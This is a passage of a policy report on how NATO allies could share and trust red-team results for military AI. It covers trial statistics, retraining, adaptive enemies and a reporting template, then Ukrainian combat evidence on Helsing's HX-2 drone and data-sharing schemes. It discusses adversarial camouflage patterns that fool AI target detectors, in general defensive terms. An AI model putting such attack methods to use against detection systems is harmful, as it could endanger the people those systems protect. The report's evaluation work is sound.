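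The summary does not mention adversarial testing. The standard has to put NATO's six principles for responsible use into practice, and one of them is reliability, so the board could require adversarial testing. But the board has also been told not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly, and a project manager with a tight deadline may well consider a month of red-teaming unnecessary.

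NATO's own bodies would have to comply with the standard once the board issued it, and allies could use it if they wished. Until then, the leaders of NATO's AI projects are to assess themselves periodically. A self-assessment can remind a team of something it forgot, but it is weak evidence for an outsider, because a team that has overlooked an attack will also overlook it when filling in the form.

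### What 59 clean trials show

Certificates suit products that stay the same for a while. AI models change often, and opponents look for new ways to fool them, so a test result can lose its value much faster.

Suppose Britain paints a pattern on a truck and flies a drone past it 59 times. The drone's detector finds the truck every time, so the attack has never worked. If the attack really worked with probability p on each flight, and the flights were independent, the chance of 59 failures in a row would be

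(1 − p)⁵⁹

An attack that succeeds 5% of the time would fail on all 59 flights with a probability of about 0.048. If an attack does fail on all 59, the testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 5%. With 58 flights, the probability would be 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

If Poland flies the same detector, it has good reason to want this result, because Britain has already paid for the flights and the two countries could learn more by combining their tests. If five allies each flew 59 clean trials against the same version with the same pattern, the combined 295 trials could lower the limit from 5% to about 1%.

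However, the number 59 only means this if the trials are independent. If Britain flew six times and saved ten pictures from each flight, it could report 60 successes for the detector. But pictures from one flight share the same light, angle and background, so it might be fairer to count each flight as one trial. Six clean trials show only that the attack works less than about 39% of the time.

Poland also needs to know about tests that Britain left out. Suppose the attack works 5% of the time, and a manufacturer runs the whole 59-flight test 20 times, perhaps in simulation, and reports only the best run. There is about a 63% chance that the attack fails on every flight in at least one run. The numbers in the report would be accurate, but Poland would draw the wrong conclusion from them.

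### What an update does to the result

Suppose Britain tested version 2.0 of the detector, and the manufacturer then retrains it on new footage and sends Poland version 2.1. The 59 flights are still a reason for optimism, since the two versions probably behave alike in most respects. But they no longer support the claim about 5%, because retraining can change any of a model's answers and, strictly speaking, Poland has no trials of version 2.1.

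Poland could fly 59 new trials after every update, but with monthly updates that would mean 708 flights a year for one pattern. A quicker check of five flights would catch the worst failures. It would have about a 97% chance of revealing the problem if the update made the pattern work half the time, but only a 41% chance if the pattern worked 10% of the time. After five flights in which the pattern failed, Poland could reasonably keep using the drone while it tested further, but it could not repeat the British claim.

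The more updates a system receives, the more likely it is that at least one will cause a regression. If one update in ten reopened an old weakness, the chance of this happening at least once in a year of monthly releases would be about 72%.

If version 2.1 changes only the map display, the detector's weights stay the same and the British result probably still holds. The manufacturer can use a hash to show that the weights are unchanged. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if the file does. Poland could compare the hash of its weights with the one in the British report. It would also have to check the alarm threshold and the way the software prepares each picture, since either can change the detector's answers even when the weights are the same.

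### What an enemy who adapts does to the result

Britain's figure also assumes that the enemy uses the British pattern. Suppose Britain instead tried 59 different patterns once each, chosen at random from the designs its software can generate, and none worked. It could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of such designs work, but an enemy would need to find only one that does.

If 2% of the designs work, an enemy who tries 59 of them has a chance of

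1 − 0.98⁵⁹ ≈ 70%

of finding at least one. He can then paint that design on all his trucks. From that day the attack might succeed nine times out of ten, although the British testers were honest and their arithmetic was correct. A capable enemy would probably need fewer tries, because he could use each result to improve the next pattern.

A percentage alone is a poor summary of a red-team test. An ally may learn more from a statement that four specialists with a copy of the model's weights searched for two weeks and found nothing. It can then judge the right question, which is whether its own enemy has better people, more time or better access. The French and German certificates with fixed time limits work partly in this way, since everyone knows roughly how much effort the evaluators made.

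Changed conditions also weaken the result. A pattern that stood out against green fields in July might blend into bare soil in November, so Poland would have to fly some trials in the autumn or limit its claim to summer.

### A result that an ally could accept

The Five Eyes agencies have published advice on red-teaming AI but no format for reporting the results. The table shows what a British report on the detector might include so that Poland could decide how much to rely on it. All the entries are invented.

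| Entry | Example | What Poland can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 2.0, the hash of its weights, the camera and the alarm threshold | Whether its own drones carry the same thing |
| Attacker's access | A test interface and 5,000 queries, but no weights | Whether its enemy could know more |
| Effort | Four people for two weeks | Whether its enemy could search for longer |
| Attacks | Three painted patterns and one net, including a pattern the team abandoned | What nobody has tried yet |
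| Conditions | Grassland in July, clear weather, 120 metres up | Whether its troops will fight in similar conditions |
| Definition of success | The detector fails to report the truck during a whole pass | Whether the same event would matter to its troops |
| Results | Plain truck missed in 1 of 59 flights, painted truck in 2 of 59 | How much the paint added |
| Independence | 59 separate flights over four days with three trucks | How many trials really count |
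| Testers | A government laboratory, with one engineer from the manufacturer | Whether anyone had a reason to hide a failure |
| Expiry | Repeat if the weights, threshold or camera change | When to stop relying on the report |

The report in this example is still useful despite the two misses. The attack succeeded in two of 59 trials, so the testers can be 95% confident that the painted truck escapes less than about 10% of the time. The plain truck escaped once, so the paint may have made little or no difference. A bare "pass" would leave out all of this, and two countries with different pass marks could not both use it.

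The report would be sensitive even without the files needed to print the patterns, because an enemy who read it would learn which attacks nobody had tried. A shared archive of such reports would be more dangerous than any single one. The Pentagon used a similar argument when it removed links to 25 years of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports in July 2026. It said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. POGO thinks the removal broke laws that require the reports to be public, and it found that anyone who knew the address could still open many of the files.

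The argument is weak for reports that anyone could already have copied, but it is somewhat persuasive for a new archive of red-team results. Allies could keep each report in the country that wrote it and share only an index of the systems and versions tested. Poland would then know which country to ask, though the index would have to be secret if it named weapons.

A country that accepts an ally's result can still run its own tests. Poland could accept the British result for the patterns Britain tried, use five flights to check its own version, and use the other 54 for attacks that Britain did not try. It would be less certain about the British patterns, since a second full set of clean flights would have halved the upper limit on the attack's success rate, but it might find a pattern that works. Poland would then have to warn Britain, and Britain would have to stop relying on its own report.

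## Ukrainian evidence on defeating AI-enabled weapons

Russian troops in Ukraine jam, shoot at and hide from drones every day, and they change their methods when the old ones stop working. Some of these drones use AI to find a target or to steer in the last seconds of an attack. Allied governments have good reason to want Ukraine's records, because a red team on a test range has to guess what an enemy will try. However, combat records are much harder to interpret than the results of a planned trial.

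### Why combat records are hard to interpret

At Cultana, the attackers knew what they had transmitted and when, but a Ukrainian drone crew knows only what happened on its own side. If the picture disappears 400 metres from a tank, the cause could be a jammer, a loose antenna or a bullet, and the crew can't inspect the drone because it is behind Russian lines. Nobody flies an identical mission with the jammers off for comparison. Crews also choose their missions, so they may send the drones they trust against harder targets than the ones they distrust, which would make the drones' results hard to compare.

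An attack succeeds only if every stage of it does:

P(hit) = P(launch) × P(arrive) × P(find) × P(strike)

If 90% of drones launch, 70% of those reach the area, 80% of those find a target and 70% of those strike it, about 35% of all the drones would hit a target. If AI made the final strike perfect, that would rise only to about 50%, because the earlier stages would still fail as often as before. A low hit rate is therefore weak evidence that anyone fooled the AI.

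Good camouflage is even harder to find in the records. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that software in DELTA, the country's battle management system, analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. But nobody can count a tank that neither the software nor a person noticed. Suppose there are 1,000 enemy vehicles, people find 800 of them, and the software detects 560 of those 800, or 70%. If it also misses the 200 that people missed, the true figure is 56%. Those 200 are probably the best hidden, so the records have the least data on the camouflage a red team would most want to study. The ministry also gives no figure for false alarms, such as when the software mistakes a decoy or a burnt-out wreck for a target.

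### The HX-2's first results

Combat results have been published for one AI-enabled weapon, the HX-2, a 12-kilogram attack drone from the Munich company Helsing. Helsing says AI lets the drone find and hit targets even under jamming. Ukraine sent the German defence ministry a document showing that the HX-2 had hit its target in five of 14 cases, or 36%. The newspaper WELT disclosed this, according to Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*. A POLITICO report in ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026) gives the same result.

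Both accounts attribute most of the failures to technical problems rather than Russian countermeasures. They list unstable video, limited target acquisition and what POLITICO calls "rigid sensor systems". Militarnyi calls the last of these "rigid touch control technology", which looks like a mistranslation. Militarnyi also reports that operators had to make risky manoeuvres, which would be necessary if the camera could not turn on its own.

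Bloomberg obtained a German military presentation, dated 20 November 2025, about front-line trials of Helsing's HX-2 drone. It described drones that lost contact with their operators because of jamming, had trouble launching and lacked some of their AI tools, according to Forsal's *Niemiecki startup pod ścianą. Nowy dron oblał testy w Ukrainie*. Five people familiar with the trials confirmed this, but neither defence ministry did. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* lists the missing tools as terminal guidance, midcourse navigation and visual target acquisition. Militarnyi reports that only a quarter of the drones launched in one unit's tests. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the catapult.

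| Reported problem | What failed | Would a better AI model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Drones did not take off | Catapult | No |
| Unstable video | Radio link or camera | Only if the drone could finish the attack alone |
| Jamming cut off the operator | Radio link | Only if the drone could finish the attack alone |
| Rigid sensors | Design of the drone | Probably not |
| Limited target acquisition | Camera, software or both | Perhaps |
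| Some AI tools absent | Delivery of the software | There was no model to defeat |

On this evidence, the Russians didn't deceive the HX-2's AI. Jamming seems to have worked partly because the drones lacked AI terminal guidance, which is meant for when the operator loses the picture. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* blames Russian jamming for the 36%, which conflicts with POLITICO and WELT. The accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because a poor transmitter, a jammer or both can make the picture unstable.

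Helsing disputes much of this. Helsing (2026) said on 19 January that Ukraine had approved the drone for frontline use after successful tests, and that the unit that tested it had requested over 1,000 more. It also claimed hit rates at or close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. According to The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*, the company called Bloomberg's main source "unapproved and unverified". Kyiv Post reports that it also denied a high failure rate at take-off. Helsing told POLITICO that only a "low double-digit" number of the drones had yet flown at the front, too few for reliable conclusions.

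Helsing is right that 14 missions are too few to establish a hit rate, since the 95% confidence range runs from about 13% to 65%. But if the drone hit 80% of the time in those conditions, the chance of five or fewer hits would be about 0.04%. The missions are therefore good evidence that this version did much worse at the front than on test ranges, though they can't show why.

The dispute about orders is partly about what counts as an order. A frontline unit can ask for 1,000 drones while the government paying for them waits to order. Forsal reports that Germany, which was paying, did not plan to order more until Ukraine showed interest.

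The affair is also rare public evidence of one government giving another a finding about a specific weapon. Ukraine told Germany which stages of the attack had failed, and the public learned of it from leaks. Favourable results become public more easily. No leak was needed for Defense News (2026) to report that Ukrainian forces claim an interception rate of about 99% for Germany's IRIS-T air-defence system. An ally relying on press reports to judge German weapons would therefore see a mixture of advertising and leaked complaints.

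### What changed in 2026

The HX-2 later hit 15 of 17 targets in May 2026 at Flytrap 5.0, an exercise in Lithuania with American and British forces, according to Razomua's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. If the hit rate had not changed since the earlier 5 of 14, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The improvement could have come from changes in the drone, the opposition or both.

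A WELT report from June, which the Ukrainian site InternetUA summarises, describes a US Army exercise in Lithuania, probably the same one, where soldiers faced powerful jamming like Russia's. An American reconnaissance drone could not work effectively under the jamming, so the soldiers used the HX-2 to search for and follow targets as well as strike them. Helsing says it substantially reworked the HX-2 after combat feedback. If so, Ukrainian findings helped produce a weapon that coped with jamming better than the American drone.

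Helsing then claimed a "100% strike rate" over three weeks of trials in Portugal, some against moving targets, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*. The European Defence Agency ran the campaign with the Portuguese armed forces, and jamming blocked satellite navigation completely, even at the target. This was a demanding test of navigation, but the complaints from Ukraine had been about the operator's radio and video links.

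A defence industry source also told Rozouvan that Ukrainian troops had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025 and valued the drone near Donetsk, where other drones lose their Starlink connection. Helsing had reported only a low double-digit number of its drones at the front by early February, so nearly all of those missions must have come later. The missions show that soldiers want the drone, but a hit rate from even 200 of them, with the software version and the reason for each miss, would be far more useful to an ally than either the 14 or the 17.

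### JATEC and the innovation contests

NATO collects Ukrainian experience mainly through the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) in Bydgoszcz, Poland, which it runs jointly with Ukraine. Uriadovyi Kurier, the Ukrainian government's newspaper, reports that Ukraine has the same status there as NATO members, as it does in few other places in the alliance. Ukrainian experts work with allied analysts as equals on changes to NATO doctrine.

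JATEC's spokesman told RMF24's *Cztery lata wojny i lekcje dla Zachodu* that the centre receives information directly from Ukraine and turns it into recommendations on what works, what doesn't and what NATO should change. Meetings with people who have returned from the front matter as much as written reports. Ukraine can also report a problem that existing equipment doesn't solve, and JATEC then looks for help among universities, start-ups and NATO's own commands. The centre planned 23 projects for 2026.

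Some Ukrainian evidence reaches allied soldiers quickly. In September 2026, Interfax-Ukraine reported on three weeks of seminars in Lublin, where Ukrainians taught Polish and German officers about drones and electronic warfare. A captain who learns there how crews recognise jamming can use that knowledge immediately, without a test report. She would learn less about whether her own army's target detector has a weakness, because finding one requires access to the detector.

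JATEC also played a leading part in three NATO innovation contests for Ukraine in 2025. One sought ways to counter drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the operator's commands and the video, so this one change in tactics made radio jamming ineffective against the drones, and defenders had to go back to detecting them and shooting them down. The selected entries included a low-cost 3D radar from Canada, an AI-controlled gun turret from the American company Sentradel and an automated turret from Ukraine's DONS.

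In the contest on aerial threats, one of the selected entries was AI from the company Alta Ares that guides drones onto airborne targets. Uriadovyi Kurier mentions confirmed hits on Russian Shahed, Gerbera and Supercam drones. A hit on a Gerbera may not be a success, because Russia often sends these cheap drones among the Shaheds as decoys to draw interceptors. To judge the AI, a buyer would need to know how often it could tell Gerberas from Shaheds and how many interceptors it used on decoys.

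The contests are open to products from several countries, and Ukraine is meant to benefit first. The terms are less favourable after the prize. By early 2026 JATEC was still arranging contracts for winners of the contests on fibre-optic drones and glide bombs, with money from NATO's assistance fund for Ukraine. At a conference in Warsaw in December 2026, more than 160 participants set priorities for military cooperation between NATO and Ukraine in 2027, according to UNN's *НАТО та Україна визначили пріоритети військової співпраці на 2027 рік* (2026).

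NATO also has an older lessons-learned centre, the JALLC in Lisbon. It calls an observation that survives analysis a "lesson identified", and calls it a "lesson learned" only after someone has fixed the problem and checked the result. By that standard, the leaked HX-2 findings were lessons identified in November 2025. They would become lessons learned once the new version performed well at the front, where the old one had failed.

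### The German and British agreements

Governments also make their own arrangements to get Ukrainian data. On 14 April 2026 Germany and Ukraine signed a memorandum that Kyiv describes as its first agreement on exchanging defence data. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (*Ukraine and Germany sign a memorandum on defence data exchange*), it covers the performance of German weapons, including two kinds of howitzer and IRIS-T. Germany also gets data from DELTA and other systems for training AI. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, adds that the two countries will develop a joint system for analysing the weapons.

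Neither side named the HX-2 among the weapons, although the list was not exhaustive. It would be the obvious one to add, since Germany learns mostly about barrels and ammunition from the howitzers. According to Defense News, an informal version of this exchange already existed, and the agreement was part of a €4 billion package of military support. Ukraine therefore received mostly weapons in return, including several hundred Patriot missiles.

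Britain and Ukraine signed an AI partnership on 24 August 2026. Under the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, they will develop models together and carry out "joint assurance", which usually means gathering evidence that a system is safe and works as intended. Each country keeps control of its own data, and they may share the results with other allies only "by mutual agreement". The declaration isn't legally binding, and the two countries promised more detailed arrangements within a few months.

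The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes the first pilot projects, with Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One turns buried fibre-optic cables into an alarm system for military bases and could later protect prisons and airports. Another explores low-power AI chips. These projects are some way from showing what defeats a British target detector. That work may come later. A defence source told Janes in August that the government was considering using the Ukrainian data for target identification and decision support.

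### Brave1 and Avengers Labs

Companies can go to Ukraine directly through a scheme called Test in Ukraine, in which foreign partners try their products in combat conditions and get feedback from soldiers. The scheme works alongside Brave1, a state-backed cluster that funds weapons developers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*. Odessa Journal gives the example of the American company Shield AI, which is working with Ukraine to put its Hivemind autonomy software on Ukrainian drones.

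This is the most realistic opposition a start-up could face. Ukraine sees the result because its own troops do the testing, and the company learns what went wrong. The company's home government may have to ask either of them for the result, much as it would after a test at one of DIANA's centres.

Ukraine also offers data for training and testing models. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, the new defence minister, promised a system for allies to train AI on frontline data, which he said had "extraordinary value" (The Straits Times, *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*). He had called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations. In March the cabinet adopted the resolution needed to give partners access (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data*, 2026). A separate platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, lets Ukrainian companies train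 and validate algorithms with Palantir's software (Gosselin-Malo, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, 2026).

The platform for foreign partners is Avengers Labs, which holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, infantry, drones and other targets. Companies sign a licence and must have no owners or businesses in Russia. Britain was the first foreign government to get access. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, sets out the terms:

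- Ukraine removes identifying details and releases the data after a delay, to protect troops who are still fighting.
- British companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset.
- The British ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, especially technology that works without satellite navigation or good communications.

A red team could use such a platform if its licence allowed it. For example, it could add a printed pattern to 1,000 pictures of tanks and compare how many the detector missed with and without the pattern. The unaltered pictures would serve as a control group, which combat lacks. The results would still need checking outdoors, as Woo and Lee's did. The pictures also show only what drones and people managed to see, so the best camouflage would be missing from both the training and the test.

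### What Ukraine sees in return

| Route | Allied findings that Ukraine probably sees | What an ally could still keep back |
|---|---|---|
| JATEC | The centre's analyses and recommendations | National test results that no member brings to Bydgoszcz |
| German memorandum | Joint analysis of German weapons used in Ukraine | Germany's own trials and its manufacturers' data |
| British partnership | Results of joint assurance | Tests of purely British systems |
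| Test in Ukraine | How the product performed, from its own troops | The company's later tests and fixes |
| Avengers Labs | Results of joint projects | Weaknesses a company finds in its own model |

Fedorov said in March that Ukraine wanted joint analysis, joint training of models and new technology in return for opening its data, according to The Insider. Outside JATEC, where Ukraine has a formal position, how much it sees of the results will depend on contracts and goodwill. A licence could oblige a British company to tell Ukraine about any pattern that defeats a detector the company trained on Ukrainian pictures. Ukraine would need to know, because the same pattern might hide a Russian tank, and it would be in a strong position to insist on such a clause.

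Ukraine is outside NATO and the Five Eyes, so American officials need a separate decision before giving it classified findings. Ukraine also restricts access to its own data, though this gets less attention. It has commercial and diplomatic reasons to do so, because allies must offer something in return for access. An ally that could download 5 million frames would have no reason to negotiate again. Ukraine also has a military reason, since a leak would show Russia which of its vehicles and disguises the drones had spotted.

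Such bargains can leave allies with unequal knowledge. In 2026 Germany had the analysis of its weapons, and Britain had access to Avengers Labs. If each found a different weakness in the same kind of detector, Estonia might not learn about either, even though a Russian attack would affect it first.

### How fast the evidence ages

Drone designs in Ukraine change every six weeks, according to C-UAS Hub. Ukraine hasn't disclosed how long it delays the data in Avengers Labs, but a three-month delay would put the newest pictures two design changes behind. The delay matters more for a model that recognises drones than for one that recognises tanks, which change slowly. It matters most for jamming, since an operator can change a radio frequency in an afternoon.

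Procurement of the HX-2 has been slow by comparison. The German presentation on its faults dates from 20 November 2025. Exactly a year later, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reported that two variants of German attack drone, probably from Helsing and its competitor Stark, had just passed live-fire trials. At six weeks per design change, the Ukrainian side would have made more than eight changes in that year. By then, Germany needed to know what had defeated drones in October 2026.

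Allies can still use old evidence as a list of things to test, even after the jammers it describes are obsolete. The findings from 2025 suggest testing every new drone with its video link cut, with its catapult cold and wet, and with a decoy beside the target.

### Lessons that allies have used or delayed

Germany has adopted several lessons from Ukraine. Defense News reports that German companies learned about barrel wear from howitzers that Ukraine fired more often than NATO had expected. It also links the new Leopard 2A8 tank's use of Trophy, an Israeli system that destroys incoming projectiles, to experience in Ukraine. Neither lesson concerns AI, and in both cases the cause of the problem was clear enough for engineers to act on. Engineers can measure a worn barrel or photograph a burnt tank, but the cause of a lost video feed is open to dispute.

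In early 2026 the German government asked parliament to approve €267.7 million for 4,350 HX-2 drones and related equipment, with 15% payable in advance, even though its ministry had the Ukrainian figures. Two officials told POLITICO that the ministry was taking those figures into account. Germany also planned to split its attack drone order between Helsing, which makes the HX-2, and Stark, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. Buying a drone after a poor first result can be reasonable if the maker has fixed it. But POLITICO could not tell whether Germany was buying the version that had failed in Ukraine, and Helsing cited confidentiality when asked about variants. Without knowing the version, parliament could not tell whether the 36% figure applied to the drones Germany was buying.

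Ukrainians helped develop a British "hunter-killer" drone, which the company Applied Intuition flew more than 200 times. RBC-Ukraine reported that by May 2026 the company was waiting for the Ministry of Defence to decide on further funding, because a disagreement with the Treasury had held up the defence investment plan since the previous autumn. The project's manager called the pace of change in drone warfare terrifying. After a half-year delay, a drone has to face jammers that did not exist when it was last tested.
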